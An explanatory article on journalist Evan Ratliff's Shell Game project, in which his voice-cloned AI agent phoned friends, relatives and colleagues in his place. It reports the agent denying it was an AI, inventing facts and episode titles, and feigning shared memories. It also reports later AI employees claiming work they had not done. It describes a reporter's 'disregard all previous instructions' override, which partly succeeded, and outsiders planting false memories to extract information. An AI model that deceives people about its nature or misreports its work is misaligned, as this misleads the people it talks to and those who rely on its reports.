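# Evan Ratliff's AI voice clone and the people who knew him: the Shell Game calls to friends, family and colleagues

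## How Ratliff built the agent and recorded its calls

In 2024 the journalist Evan Ratliff cloned his own voice, connected it to a chatbot and a phone line, and let it talk to people in his place. It spoke to strangers, friends, relatives and colleagues, and he had told most of his friends nothing about it. He recorded the calls and broadcast a selection in the first season of the podcast Shell Game (2024), which ran for six weekly episodes from 9 July to 13 August.

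People who knew Ratliff appear in only part of the season. Episode 1 is mainly calls to customer service lines, with some early tests on his wife. In episodes 2, 3 and 4 the synthetic voice talks to telephone scammers, copies of itself and therapists. His friends, colleagues and professional contacts take up most of episode 5, which is about work, and his friends and family take up nearly all of episode 6. That September Latif Nasser, a host of the public-radio programme Radiolab, replayed most of episode 5 in the programme's *Shell Game* (2024) and questioned Ratliff about it.

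Ratliff founded The Atavist Magazine, writes for Wired and The New Yorker and has co-hosted the podcast Longform, according to his Penguin Random House biography, *Evan Ratliff*. Many readers knew him for a stunt that began in August 2009, when he tried to disappear for 30 days under a false name and Wired offered $5,000 to anyone who could find him. He would collect $3,000 himself if he lasted the month, Heussner (2009) reported for ABC News in *'Missing' Wired Magazine Writer Tracked Down*. Readers found him in September. According to CBS News' *A Disappearing Act*, the idea came from an earlier article about someone who faked their own death, and Ratliff felt that article had missed what disappearing was like.

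In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalled that there was already so much hype about chatbots in 2024 that he saw nothing for a reporter to add. That changed when he began to play with voice cloning and called his wife using his cloned voice. In Shell Game's opening episode, *Quality Assurance* (2024), he describes sending out replicas of himself as roughly the opposite of his 2009 project, in which he tried to shed his identity.

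### A voice, a language model and a phone line

A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a person's voice, made from recordings, that can speak any text. Ratliff made his with ElevenLabs, which sells the service to anyone who signs up. An "instant" clone cost $5 a month and needed a few minutes of audio, while a "professional" one cost $20 a month and needed at least half an hour, preferably recorded in a studio. Ratliff had plenty of clean recordings because he had hosted three podcasts. He uploaded a few hours of them, and the professional clone was ready a couple of hours later.

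A voice clone on its own only reads out what somebody types. Ratliff played a few messages into friends' voicemail and got bored. To write the clone's lines in a conversation, he used a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. The voice clone, the language model and the phone line together make up a voice agent, which is what people heard when they thought they were on the phone with Ratliff.

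Each turn of a call has three steps. Software converts the other person's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and the voice clone speaks it. The agent then waits for the person to speak again.

Ratliff built his first version early in 2024 from browser plugins and audio-routing software. He told the interviewer in FARSIGHT's *is anyone there?* that it took him a few weeks to get working. He then found that several companies already sold the complete system as a service. He tried a number of them and settled on Vapi, a platform for software developers that runs the transcription, language model and voice together and connects them to a phone number. Vapi is a natural fit for call centres, and its agents can hold many conversations at once. Ratliff could have as many numbers as he wanted, and nobody at the company controlled whom he called. The work has since become easier.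 In February 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that he had just set up a clone for someone else, including the phone line, in about 15 minutes.

In every call, the language model received and produced only text, so a friend's laugh or worried tone could influence the reply only if the transcription put it into words. In May 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced a system that would process the sound itself, but Ratliff explains on Radiolab that platforms like Vapi were still waiting for access to it months later.

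Ratliff put much of his effort into reducing latency, the delay between the end of one speaker's words and the agent's reply. In the first episode of Shell Game, he says humans take around 200 to 500 milliseconds to reply. His agent took up to 3,000 milliseconds because it had to finish its three steps before it could make a sound. With advice from hobbyists on YouTube and the chat platform Discord, he cut the delay to 1,200 milliseconds, or 800 on a good day. He thought that was "good enough to pass", though it was still at least 300 milliseconds slower than the slow end of the human range. In *Journalist Evan Ratliff’s new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI voice*, the Semafor reporter Albergotti (2024) wrote that the delays in his own interview with the agent made it fairly obvious that he was not talking to a human. Slow replies also cause the agent and the other person to talk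 over each other, because the person has often started to speak again by the time the answer arrives.

Vapi had settings that could make the agent harder to recognize as an AI. One added "um" and "uh" to its speech, and another had it murmur "yeah" or "mm-hmm" while the other person was talking. Ratliff could also add office background noise. He experimented with temperature, which controls how random the language model's output is. He raised it from 0.1 to the maximum of 2, where the agent spoke gibberish, then lowered it to around 0.5.

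The language model changed during the project. Albergotti reported that Ratliff was using OpenAI's GPT-4o by the time the podcast came out. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, when he had already been making calls for months, so the earlier calls must have run on an older model. In one of them, the agent stops in the middle of a customer service conversation and reads out a notice that Ratliff has reached his usage cap for GPT-4.

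### From one-line prompts to an 8,000-word biography

A prompt is a set of written instructions that tell the agent who it is and what the call is for. Ratliff's first prompts were about a sentence long. In one, he told the agent that it was Evan, calling his wife to discuss what to do with the children on a snow day. The language model supplied everything else, making up any facts it didn't have.

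Ratliff added some of the later instructions to fix mistakes. On customer service calls, the agent would sometimes swap roles and start talking as the company's representative, so he added a line telling it not to. By the third episode, Shell Game's *Conversations With Myself* (2024), his prompts had two parts. The first covered behaviour: be concise, converse like a human, don't repeat yourself. The second gave the agent its role as Evan Ratliff in a particular situation.

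When the agent called people he knew, Ratliff tailored its role to each call. Before it called a friend who followed the US men's soccer team, he told it to be excited about that night's match, and at half-time he rewrote the prompt and had it call again. For work calls, he gave it a purpose, such as discussing a partnership over a podcast. For journalistic interviews, he gave it the notes he would have written for himself, a mix of questions and points to cover. Writing them took no longer than preparing to do the interview in person, he says on Radiolab, and the agent generally stuck closely to anything resembling a script.

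None of this gave the agent much information about Ratliff's life. The language model had picked up some facts from the internet during its training, such as where he grew up and that he was a journalist, but he had to provide private details himself. Retraining such a model was far beyond his means. A couple of months after he started using Vapi, however, the company added a knowledge base, which lets users attach documents for the agent to draw on during a call. Vapi seems to have intended it for material like calendars and product information, but Ratliff wrote an autobiography for it.

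Ratliff wrote a document of about 8,000 words about himself for the therapy episode, Shell Game's *Take a Deep Breath* (2024), so that the agent would have real problems to talk about. It covered his childhood, mental health, failed relationships, setbacks and private hopes. He then uploaded it to a start-up he admits he knew almost nothing about. The agent used the document, but it sometimes presented worries from years earlier as current.

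Ratliff left the biography attached after the therapy sessions, so on later calls the agent could bring up true details that a stranger would be unlikely to know. When it spoke to one of Ratliff's oldest friends, it correctly said that Ratliff and the friend had known each other since junior high school. Ratliff also added an instruction to keep his private information from everyone except close friends, so how much a person might hear about his life depended on how the language model applied the instruction.

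Once the prompt was in place, Ratliff started a call by typing in a phone number and clicking a button. He says in Shell Game that he would hesitate before clicking, and he compares the nervousness to realising that you have dialled somebody by accident. He usually could not hear the call as it happened, so he could not step in when it upset someone. He received a recording and a transcript seconds or minutes after it ended. He did listen on mute to a session with a human therapist, because the agent had already wasted one $90 appointment by failing to get through the phone menu. He also listened to a video call with his father, described in Shell Game's last episode, *The Future Isn't Real* (2024).

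### Why Ratliff rejects "fooled" as the test

Everybody asked Ratliff whether the agent fooled people. He says on Radiolab that "For the most part, no", it did not fool his colleagues, but they often did not realise at once that they were talking to an AI. They knew that something was wrong but could not say what.

He had begun to doubt the question earlier, on the customer service calls. In the first episode of Shell Game he suggests asking "whether it met or violated the expectations of the person it was talking to". People who pick up a phone assume by default that the voice is human, is telling the truth and won't say anything bizarre. Unless the agent clearly broke one of those expectations, most people treated it as real, whatever they privately believed. In Marketplace's *Can AI accurately simulate a human?* (2024), he said he thought some people did suspect an AI but carried on because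 the agent kept giving them something to respond to and the only alternative was to hang up.

This seems right but incomplete. It explains how a conversation can last 20 minutes without the person on the other end ever deciding what they are talking to. But it makes success hard to measure. Somebody who stays on the line may be convinced, or may be polite, curious or enjoying the joke, and the length of the call doesn't show which. Customer service workers, on whom Ratliff first tried the idea, are also a special case because talking to odd callers is their job.

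Friends had good reason to expect Ratliff himself, because the calls came from his own number or the agent answered when they rang it. They also knew how he talks. Ratliff told Marketplace that friends often said the agent was far too energetic to be him, a fault no stranger could have spotted. The same agent, with the same delay, could therefore fool a call-centre worker but be found out by an old friend within a few sentences.

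Ratliff's own rough estimates fit that pattern. He told Marketplace that people realised they were talking to an AI most of the time, particularly if they knew him. He told FARSIGHT that most people who didn't know him probably believed they were speaking to a human, if a strange one. Chloe Walker, who reviewed the series in Podcast Review's *Shell Game Unpacks AI with Humor and Humanity*, had the impression from the broadcast calls that almost all the friends and family quickly realised it wasn't him.

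### What kind of evidence the recordings are

Nobody has published how many calls there were, how many friends and relatives received one, or how many of them noticed it was an AI. The closest the series comes to a figure is Ratliff's remark that he made "dozens" of customer service calls. Any statement about what most people did is therefore based on his impression, or on a listener's impression of the calls he chose to play.

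Ratliff chose which calls to include in Shell Game. The closing credits thank the friends and others who dealt with the agent, "including many you've heard and others you haven't". A call to his brother gets one sentence in the same episode, because technical trouble kept it from getting far. The funny and painful calls are probably over-represented, since Ratliff was making a podcast and paying for it himself. He also waited until after the calls to ask for permission to use the recordings.

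Within those limits, the recordings are good evidence of what was said. The production notes state that all the calls are real and that the producers cut no silences and did not enhance the audio, so the awkward pauses on the podcast are the ones that occurred in the calls. Listeners mostly hear excerpts interspersed with Ratliff's commentary, though paying subscribers could hear many of the calls in full. The series can show what people were thinking only through their remarks during the calls and what they told Ratliff afterwards, which he often paraphrases.

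Ratliff called his friends one at a time over several months, whenever a suitable moment came up, while the language model, the prompts and the delay were all changing. Some had a head start, such as a lawyer friend he had already called with a barely working version. If one friend caught on faster than another, the reason could be the friend or the version of the agent.

It is also hard to tell how much of the agent's behaviour was scripted, because Ratliff quotes or summarises the prompts for only some of his calls. He made the same point to Clearer Thinking about other people's experiments, saying that without the prompt you cannot know how much of an AI's conduct is "a stage play". In the last episode, a woman who had phoned in to answer questions about AI began to suspect that she was speaking to one. The agent replied that we all wear different masks sometimes, which sounds improvised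 but was a line Ratliff had put in the prompt.

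## Work calls and interviews, and what the agent made up

From April 2024, Ratliff often had the agent take work calls in his place. His main job at the time was making Shell Game, so the agent looked for a partner, publicity and legal advice for the podcast, and later did some of the reporting. He did not want it to make or host the show. In *My Digital Twin* (2024), the Shell Game episode about these calls, he says he wanted to find out on his own terms what being replaced would feel like. He had already found one of his books, which had taken him five years, in a database of texts that developers had used to train language models.

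### Calls to colleagues

Mangesh Hattikudur is a friend of Ratliff's who runs the podcast company Kaleidoscope. They had a call scheduled that April about whether Kaleidoscope would help make and distribute the podcast, and the agent took the call. It chatted about a coffee the week before and a trip to New Orleans the previous autumn, then asked if Hattikudur still wanted to do the show. Hattikudur laughed at almost every line and said he was very interested. Ratliff was in a hurry and made the podcast independently, though he wondered afterwards whether the agent could have closed the deal. Ratliff doesn't say when Hattikudur realised he was talking to an AI.

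The agent called Seyward Darby, a former colleague at The Atavist Magazine who had launched a podcast there, to ask for free promotion. It said it had been great to see her and her husband at a party the night before, and asked if it could put the Shell Game trailer in the feed of her last show. "Yeah, sure," she said. The agent asked what she needed from it to get started. Darby asked what this weird recording was. The agent treated her question as a new topic and suggested that somebody might be looking back on their past experiences. She laughed, said "This is mildly terrifying" and hung up.

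In the final episode of Shell Game, Darby says that for a second she wondered what universe she had been dropped into. She says she "obviously" knew it was AI, but she was also asking herself whether Ratliff was all right and what the thing wanted from her. The call unsettled her even though she had identified the voice correctly, so counting only the people who were fooled would leave out her reaction.

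A colleague named Doug made some small talk with the agent, then said he thought something was going on. The agent said it was sorry to hear that. It joined a group call late and said it was only there to listen. It repeated this several times and then seems to have kept commenting while someone else was speaking, until a participant brought up the star-six mute command.

These calls fit Ratliff's summary that most colleagues sensed something was wrong before they knew it was an AI. He adds that how wrong it sounded depended on "whether the AI was acting up that day". Some people seemed surprised that he didn't come on the line to finish the call once they had worked it out. They could hang up and text him, possibly to say they would never work with him again, or have the conversation they would have had with him with the AI instead.

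Chris Giovinazzo, one of Ratliff's oldest friends and a partner at an Atlanta law firm, recognised the agent at once because a much cruder version had called him before, but he talked to it anyway. Ratliff really wanted to know whether the US rules on robocalls covered what he was doing. Giovinazzo met the agent's small talk with mock tenderness ("it means a lot to me that you call"), and the agent took him literally and said it felt the same way. It then asked him Ratliff's question clearly. Giovinazzo said he doubted the rules applied but would have to check, and the agent repeated this back almost word for word, as if it were the lawyer. He told it that it didn't seem to need him and quoted his rate of $1,200 an hour. It asked him to do a favour for an old friend instead. He finally gave an informal opinion that Ratliff was probably in the clear but should be careful.

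Ratliff was sitting outside with his lunch and a book. When he heard the recording, he thought the discussion was as good as one he would have had himself, and maybe better, since he would have spent another 20 minutes on politics. Giovinazzo was less kind about the voice, which he found "a little too cocaine-y for your actual way of talking". The call was also about the easiest test Ratliff could have set, because the lawyer knew he was talking to an AI, enjoyed it, and was used to giving Ratliff free advice. Ratliff concedes on Radiolab that it was "all a little staged", because he would have loved to have the conversation himself.

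### Interviewing and being interviewed

Journalists who write about AI often reassure themselves that it may produce articles but won't go out and talk to people. Ratliff wanted to believe this too, but he was curious enough to have the agent interview Nikhil Gupta, a co-founder of Vapi, the platform it ran on. He expected Gupta to recognise a clone, but thought he could hardly hang up on a voice agent without undermining his own product.

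Gupta laughed within seconds, probably partly because Ratliff had mistakenly left Vapi's office background noise on. He and the agent talked for 15 minutes, and the agent worked through the questions and points in its prompt. Gupta told it how he had met his co-founder on their first day at university, and how hard it is for software to tell a pause from the end of a speaker's turn. When it asked whether any customers were cloning themselves, he described one that was building clones of celebrities, and said he would like to make a clone of himself for his mother because he was always busy. The agent replied "That sounds wild", which Ratliff admits he has said at similar moments in interviews.

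Ratliff thought the agent had covered most of what he would have covered. Listening later, he also heard places where he would have interrupted or asked a follow-up, and the interview struck him as "obligatory". He had phoned Gupta himself as soon as it ended, partly to apologise, which used up some of the time he had saved. He hadn't yet read the transcript and repeated many of the same topics. Gupta told both of them that the speed of change was scary and that having "skin in the game" gave him some influence over it. Ratliff wondered if the agent had got the more emotional answer, perhaps because people talk more freely when nobody is really listening. One pair of interviews is weak evidence for this, because the agent had asked first, as Ratliff concedes, and Gupta builds voice agents, so he is more comfortable with them than most interviewees.

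Reed Albergotti of Semafor then wanted to interview Ratliff about the podcast, and Ratliff had the agent take the call. This time it had no list of questions. Ratliff wrote in the prompt that the agent was Evan Ratliff, a journalist launching a podcast called Shell Game, and that a reporter was calling to interview him. He also added rough episode summaries to the knowledge base, but the agent had to supply everything else.

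Albergotti first thought his AirPods were broken, then recognised the delay and asked if this was the AI clone. The agent agreed that it was "diving into the world of AI voice cloning" for the podcast. He asked whether he would get to talk to the real Evan. It said he already was and that it had saved the clone for the experiment. Albergotti said for the record that he knew he was talking to an AI, and kept talking.

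He also told it to disregard all its previous instructions, a well-known trick for taking control of a chatbot. Albergotti wrote that this worked easily, but the recording suggests that it only partly worked. The agent listed the US presidents in alphabetical order when he asked, but when he complimented its speed, it said that "all that investigative work" must be keeping its brain sharp, so it was still playing Ratliff.

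Albergotti could check two of the agent's other answers. It said that its main language model was GPT-3, when Ratliff was using GPT-4o. It also gave him six episode titles, including "AI Family Ties" and "The Voice That Wasn't". Ratliff calls the titles "entirely fabricated", but the last one, "The Future Isn't Real", was the title of the sixth episode, released a week after he said this. The show doesn't explain the match. The title may have been in the summaries, or Ratliff may have liked the agent's invention and kept it. Coincidence seems unlikely. Most of the other titles suit the season's subjects ("The Scam Game", "A Therapist's Tale"), so the agent was probably making up headings for summaries it had.

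This call made Ratliff worry about what the agent had made up, because a reporter might print it. He would have to spend whatever time the agent saved him correcting its claims, since it had been "straight-up lying on my behalf". He texted Albergotti to correct the facts, and Albergotti joked in his article that he wasn't totally sure those texts came from the real Ratliff either. Ratliff concluded that he couldn't trust the agent as a worker, even with the things it did well.

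Giovinazzo, Gupta and Albergotti all recognised the agent almost immediately, and they had the longest and most useful conversations with it. Darby and Doug took longer to work out what was wrong, and their calls went badly. In this small and selected group, recognising the agent did less harm to a call than being unsure about it. But the people who stayed on had their own reasons, since one was a friend in on the joke, one had built the platform and one had an article to write.

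### Why the agent makes things up

In the third episode of Shell Game, Ratliff distinguishes two things the agent does. Sometimes it gets a checkable fact wrong, which people in the field call hallucinating. On one scam call, it gave an age and a date of birth that didn't match. At other times it is "riffing without regard for the truth", like a childhood friend who makes up stories about summer camp to have something to say. If somebody asks the agent what it has been up to, there is no correct answer. Ratliff suspects that the riffing would continue even if developers eliminated hallucinations.

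Calling itself GPT-3 was a hallucination in this sense. The person on the phone can't always tell the difference, and the same process produces both. The language model predicts what a human would say next, and a human who gets a friendly question usually has an answer. Ratliff told Hattikudur on the podcast Part Time Genius that once a conversation leaves the agent's scope of knowledge, the agent will make something up "to try to satisfy the conversation". The crudest examples come from the early customer service calls, where the agent gave its account number as 123456789 and, when the company couldn't find the account, apologised and offered 987654321.

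By February 2026, Ratliff was comparing such fabrications to confabulation, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage fill gaps in their memory. If asked about a breakfast they can't remember, they may say they had eggs because eggs are a common breakfast. He told Clearer Thinking that humans are partly to blame, because the people who rate models' answers during training like "plausible sounding nonsense".

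The agent's inventions are clearest in the calls between two copies of it, because no human was there to prompt them. Ratliff had told the copies little more than the names of some family members. One recalled a barbecue at its place, and the other said the barbecue had been a blast and that it had since taken up photography. They arranged a "photo walk" for 11 a.m. the next weekend at the park they used to go to. Ratliff had never heard of a photo walk and had taken only casual snaps since college. In another call, one copy collected rare books and the other had got into geocaching, a treasure hunt that uses GPS. He liked these "weird lies". Each copy usually accepted whatever the other had just said, but not always. When one complained that the other had missed a lunch date, the second replied that it didn't remember any such plan. The first apologised, and the second suggested lunch.

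The agent also claimed to remember something the other person had brought up. During the legal call, Giovinazzo joked that Ratliff had kept him off the eighth-grade basketball team by sabotaging him in a two-on-two game against someone called Hoyt. The agent said it remembered, and that "Hoyt was a beast on the court". Ratliff says only that he and Giovinazzo had both realised at the tryouts that they were bad at basketball. He doesn't say whether Hoyt existed or could play. Unless Hoyt was in the biography, the joke was the agent's only source, and it claimed to remember because an old friend would.

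The agent still made things up when it had more information. It had Ratliff's biography to draw on when it spoke to the human therapist. When she asked about previous diagnoses, it said that a professional had mentioned a tendency towards perfectionism, a word that wasn't in the biography. Ratliff could see how the language model might have inferred this from what he had written about work, and he thought the description partly fitted him, but the agent had made up the therapist who supposedly diagnosed it. When the real therapist asked where the perfectionism came from, the agent talked about growing up under pressure to be the best at everything. Ratliff noticed that her attentive questions seemed to push the agent beyond the biography, into problems he didn't feel he had.

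Other details can't be classified as true or invented. Hattikudur agreed that the New Orleans trip had been amazing, but he was laughing and may have been playing along. Ratliff never says whether the trip happened, and he doesn't comment on the party that the agent mentioned to Darby. The photo walk isn't enough reason to disbelieve both, because the agent's claim to have known Giovinazzo since junior high sounded just as glib and was true.

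For his second season, in 2025, Ratliff started a company that Radiolab describes as staffed entirely with AI agents. Inventions could last much longer than in the first season because each agent had a memory document that recorded what happened to it. Ratliff gave the chief executive, Kyle Law, a very basic role as a start-up founder and then asked about its background over the phone. It said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, none of which was in the prompt. The answer went into the memory document, which the agent drew on the next time somebody asked, and every retelling reinforced the story. Ratliff thought the document had reached about 300 pages by early 2026.

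Strangers could also plant false memories in the agents. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that if somebody wrote to one of them and mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken together, it would reply with details of where they had eaten. "They fall for that every time," he said. Giovinazzo's basketball story was harmless, but the same weakness could help an outsider talk a company's agent into giving away private information.

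### Denying that it was an AI

Ratliff wrote some of the agent's evasions himself, such as the line about masks. When another caller in the last episode of Shell Game asked outright if this was a robot, the agent answered with that line and went on to its next question about AI.

The agent seems to have improvised its denial to Albergotti. Ratliff quotes the prompt for that call and says the agent came up with everything else on the fly. But Ratliff's prompt began by telling the agent that it was Evan Ratliff, and it could not admit to being an AI without stepping out of that role.

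Nasser got a similar response when he phoned the agent for Radiolab and asked if it was the real Evan. It said yes, and that people asked it that a lot. It then agreed that they were both authentic and not clones, and praised human connection in a speech that briefly broke down into nonsense syllables.

At the end of the episode about work, the agent joins a call with the team making the podcast. They recognise it quickly because it is more enthusiastic than Ratliff. It blames the call quality, says they have caught it, then claims it was kidding and has been working on its podcast voice. In other calls, it tells a friend named John that it isn't an AI and that the problem is probably the call quality, and it gives the same excuse to another copy of itself that asks if anything seems strange. Because the excuse turns up in such different calls, it seems more likely to come from the language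 model than from something Ratliff wrote, but this is a guess, since he doesn't give the prompts for those calls.

Ratliff has warned against judging an AI without knowing its prompt. He told Clearer Thinking in February 2026 that very small changes in the instructions can alter what a language model does. He doesn't say whether he ever told the agent not to admit it was an AI, or whether he mentioned the party in Darby's prompt. The evidence from one later case is a little firmer. Kyle Law occasionally denied being an AI even though its own memory document said it was one, so at least some denials don't come from a lack of information.

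### Whether the questions would last

Albergotti also objected to the whole project. He wrote that voice cloning was "still in its infancy" and that journalism meant to raise the alarm about a new technology often misses the real issues, because nobody knows yet what they will be. In his view, Ratliff's questions might no longer matter in five or ten years.

He had asked the agent whether people would look back on the podcast as significant or as an artifact of how they once misunderstood the technology, and mentioned how silly some 1990s television about the internet looks now. The agent answered that a record of a transitional period has value even if it looks silly later, because people can see what they got right and wrong. "Nailed it," Ratliff says in his narration. He thinks he would have been more defensive and asked how often anyone listens to podcasts from ten years ago.

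On Part Time Genius, he makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on predictions about future models. He argues that people will use voice agents even if the technology never improves, including for things it does badly, so it is worth finding out now how others react to it.

Parts of the show have dated, as Albergotti expected, including the weeks Ratliff spent getting a clone onto a phone line. The fabrications have dated less. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he ended up shouting at his AI employees because they kept reporting work they hadn't done, such as tests with 200 users that never took place. Worry about AI podcast hosts has also grown. In 2024, he could point to a sports show with an AI host that its makers had cancelled within weeks, after bad press. In autumn 2026, Shell Game (2026) ran a three-part series on the flood of AI-generated podcasts, and Ratliff and his team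 made one of their own for it.

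## Calls to friends and family

The agent first called Ratliff's wife, Sam. He had told her he had cloned his voice and was trying to connect it to his phone, but not when the clone would call. He was still using an "instant" clone, and she recognised it at once and started laughing. He told Clearer Thinking that this was the "pivotal moment" in deciding to make something of the idea. The recording made him laugh out loud but also gave him a very strange feeling about the world they were about to live in. He told FARSIGHT that he didn't think the two of them had ever laughed so hard.

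Shell Game plays the snow-day call in its first episode. The agent suggested taking the children sledding and said it would check the weather. A moment later it reported a decent covering of snow. Then Sam asked if the Taylor Swift movie was streaming. The agent said it would look that up too, but then read out a note saying that it couldn't perform live searches "in this simulated environment". It can't have checked the snow either. In another call it told her, "I know this is strange, but I'm really Evan."

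Unlike Sam, most of Ratliff's friends didn't know about the joke, and he admits that being able to mess with them was one of the great joys of having the agent.

### Surprise calls to friends

In July, the agent called Ratliff's old friend Warren just before the US men's soccer team played Uruguay. Warren pretended not to know there was a game, then said of course he was pumped. He and the agent discussed an earlier defeat by Panama much as he and Ratliff normally would. Ratliff had asked the agent only to be excited, and he thought it was overdoing it. Warren then remarked that his friend was speaking in "bite sized chunks", as if this might be an AI conversation. The agent said it was perhaps practising its dramatic pauses, and that "AI or not" the conversation was too good to stop. Ratliff considered that practically a confession. Warren said he didn't know what it was but he loved it,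 and called it "the greatest conversation of my life".

When the agent called back at half-time, Warren asked it, "How do you do it?" Ratliff took this as a question about the technology. Most of his friends were shocked that it was possible. The agent answered that it was a balancing act and that some days were more productive than others. Warren said it was amazing that the agent had found a niche where it could be satisfied.

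The agent made small talk with Ali about a relaxing trip to the coast, then asked if there was anything new. Ali answered that "a fucking robot" was trying to have a conversation, and said, "Fuck you, robot Evan." Ratliff calls this a bit of a revelation, because it had not occurred to him that people who know they are talking to a machine can say whatever they want to it. He says everyone else was polite, as if they didn't want to offend it. Warren had also worked out that the agent was a machine but wanted more of it, so recognising the agent doesn't explain why the two reacted so differently.

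John, who is also a writer, talks to Ratliff all the time, especially about work, and Ratliff had found it hard not to tell him about the project. One day in April, John called him and the agent answered. It said it was just hanging out with the kids. "What is happening?" John said, and then, "Oh my God." The agent said it had heard he'd had a big story in the Wall Street Journal and asked about it. John said he wasn't sure what Ratliff was doing to him, and asked if Ratliff could hear him suffering. The agent denied being an AI and went back to the big story, saying it was really interested.

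"It's so lonely," John said. "I feel so lonely."

The agent said it was really sorry, had been feeling that way too, and that it had been a tough time for everyone. This was the usual sympathetic response to such a remark, but the agent missed that John was talking about the call itself. John may have been exaggerating a little, since people in real distress rarely ask whether anyone can hear them suffering. Ratliff still took the remark seriously, and it stayed with him.

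### The friend who feared a breakdown

In June, Ratliff was about to launch the show and was running out of people close to him who didn't know about the agent. One of the last he surprised was a friend who had texted him a few days before, excited that the friend's family had ended up by chance in the same Dallas hotel as the US soccer team. It was the sort of thing Ratliff would want to hear about.

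The agent apologised for some earlier calls that had cut out and asked about the trip. It said it had been "totally blown away" by the whole thing, and that going to the game must have been insane. "Yeah, sorry about all that," the friend said. He later told Ratliff that he had taken the enthusiasm for sarcasm. He thought he must have talked too much about the hotel and that Ratliff was making fun of him.

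He asked if it had been super annoying. "Yeah," the agent said, "I can imagine that must have been really frustrating." The agent seems to have responded as if he were complaining about something that had happened to him, but he was already worried that he had been a bore, so the reply would have sounded like agreement.

The friend changed the subject to Ratliff's camping trip. The agent said that being out in nature really clears your head, then asked if he had been on any fun trips lately, though they had discussed one moments earlier. He said yes, and it asked where. He told it that he had wanted to share this with Ratliff, who of all his friends would appreciate it the most. The agent said it was touched and asked what he had wanted to share. It asked several times before he managed to say that he had met "those guys". It also kept getting his nickname wrong. Ratliff thinks this should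 have given the agent away, but says that "by now" his friend "was in too deep."

The friend knew that something was very wrong, but he didn't know what. He wondered if somebody had kidnapped Ratliff, or if Ratliff was on drugs, and whether he should text Sam to check on him. Their families were about to spend a weekend together, so he asked when Ratliff's would arrive. The agent said Friday afternoon, suggested the beach, a restaurant and a night out, and added that they couldn't miss the game on Thursday. The friend began to think that Ratliff might have had a mental breakdown, as people they both knew had long before.

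He said he was very confused, and the agent said, "I get it." He asked if Ratliff was doing all right, and it said, "I'm hanging in there." When he asked if he could help, it told him just having him listen helped a lot. He said he would talk to Ratliff on Friday.

Ratliff explains that the cues that usually exposed the AI only made him sound "more lost, more broken" in this case. The details support this. Other friends, including Giovinazzo, heard the agent's eagerness and decided that it wasn't Ratliff. Keegan compared it to Evan turned up a notch. The friend in this case also knew that Ratliff didn't talk like that, but he concluded that Ratliff was mocking him. After that mistake, he could find a human explanation for each new oddity. Illness could plausibly explain why Ratliff would forget the subject of the conversation, keep getting his friend's name wrong and plan to go out the night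 before he arrived.

The agent's accuracy probably made things worse. It called as Ratliff, in his voice, with details about the hotel, the team and the weekend. An impostor was unlikely to have those details, and the friend had no reason to think that Ratliff owned a machine that could use them. The agent then confirmed the friend's fears by saying "I'm hanging in there", which is a normal answer to someone who asks if you are all right but also what a man in trouble might say.

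Worth magazine's review of the series singles out this call as the moment that is hard to forget and describes the friend as broken by the thought of Ratliff's collapse. The friend says nothing that strong on the recording, where he stays gentle and keeps trying to help, but Ratliff, who knows him well, hears his distress building. Ratliff says he still has trouble playing the call, and that it tortures him to hear the agent torturing his friend.

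He felt guilty but carried on. He says in Shell Game that he had come this far in trying to find out what it would feel like when voice agents began to replace people in their different roles, and he had not yet tried it as a parent or a son. This is a weak justification for risking another call like that one. He could easily have told people beforehand, which is more or less what happened with his daughters.

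### His daughters

Ratliff was more selective with his family than with his friends. He never had the agent call his mother, because he thought she might be upset. He and his sister don't talk on the phone, so she would probably have answered only if he had first texted that it was urgent, which he didn't want to do. On Radiolab he said the "squirmiest" part of the project was the conversations with relatives who didn't know about the agent, but his father is the only one of those relatives whom listeners hear at any length.

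Ratliff's daughters, aged six and nine, knew about the clone. The younger had pestered him for weeks to let her talk to it, and in August, when he was away for a couple of days, he had it call each of them before bedtime on Sam's phone. He found these prompts the hardest to write. He couldn't distil his whole relationship with his children into a prompt, and they don't much like the phone anyway, so he gave the clone a few questions he would ask when calling home from a trip.

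The six-year-old said she had been swimming and her coach had told her to keep her feet above the water and tilt her head all the way back when doing backstroke. The agent repeated this advice to her word for word. Adults found this habit annoying, but she didn't seem to care. She said her grandmother was refusing to play Boggle, and the agent suggested that her grandmother might be feeling a bit rusty.

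Then the clone told her it missed her and asked if she missed it too. "Yeah," she said. It asked if talking like this helped, even though it wasn't there in person, and she said yes again. It asked if they could prop up the phone at the dinner table so it would feel as though it was there with her. She said her parents didn't allow phones at the table.

Ratliff counts this as a point for himself and Sam against the agent. He also takes the words "my parents" as proof that she understood the agent was separate from him. That seems fair, since a child who thought she was talking to her father would be more likely to say "you". She and her sister were also used to synthetic voices. They had heard Google give directions in the car and their grandfather talk to Siri, and they knew how to get a smart speaker to tell a joke.

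Her sister was more doubtful. She told the agent that there was pizza for dinner, and that some people were reading and some were watching the rain. When it asked if talking like this made her miss it a little less, she said she didn't know, and that it was weird. Then she asked how it was, and it said it was excited about some new projects. When she asked again a little later, it mentioned the new projects again. She told it that its mother had sent a big box with six boxes of cheese sticks inside, and it suggested using them to make pizza. Ratliff says she had worked out how to make it go in circles and was having some fun with it.

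He had also told the agent to ask if she had any questions, hoping she would ask how he did the voice. Instead, she asked if he was coming home that night. The agent said it couldn't make it and suggested planning something for another evening. When she asked what time he was coming home, it said around seven, though it had no information about when he would be home. The answer did little harm because the girl knew she was talking to an AI, but a child who believed the voice was his would have waited up for him.

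### His father's call and his father's clone

The call to Ratliff's father happened before the show came out, although the last episode plays it after the girls' calls. His father, Don, is an entrepreneur and a professor of engineering and logistics who is still working in his eighties and loves technology. Ratliff had been waiting for the right moment to surprise him with the agent. Then Don, who was days away from major surgery, asked for a video call to make sure Ratliff knew what to do if something went wrong.

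Ratliff sent the agent. He expects listeners to ask what kind of person would do that in this of all conversations, and his only answer is that he thought his father would ultimately find it funny.

The voice agent had no face to show Ratliff's father, so it told him that the WiFi was acting up and that it had turned off the camera. Almost at once it began to jumble two of its sentences together. He said he couldn't hear it any more, and they spent some time confirming that they could hear each other. The agent then asked how he had been feeling since his trip to the hospital, and he started to answer.

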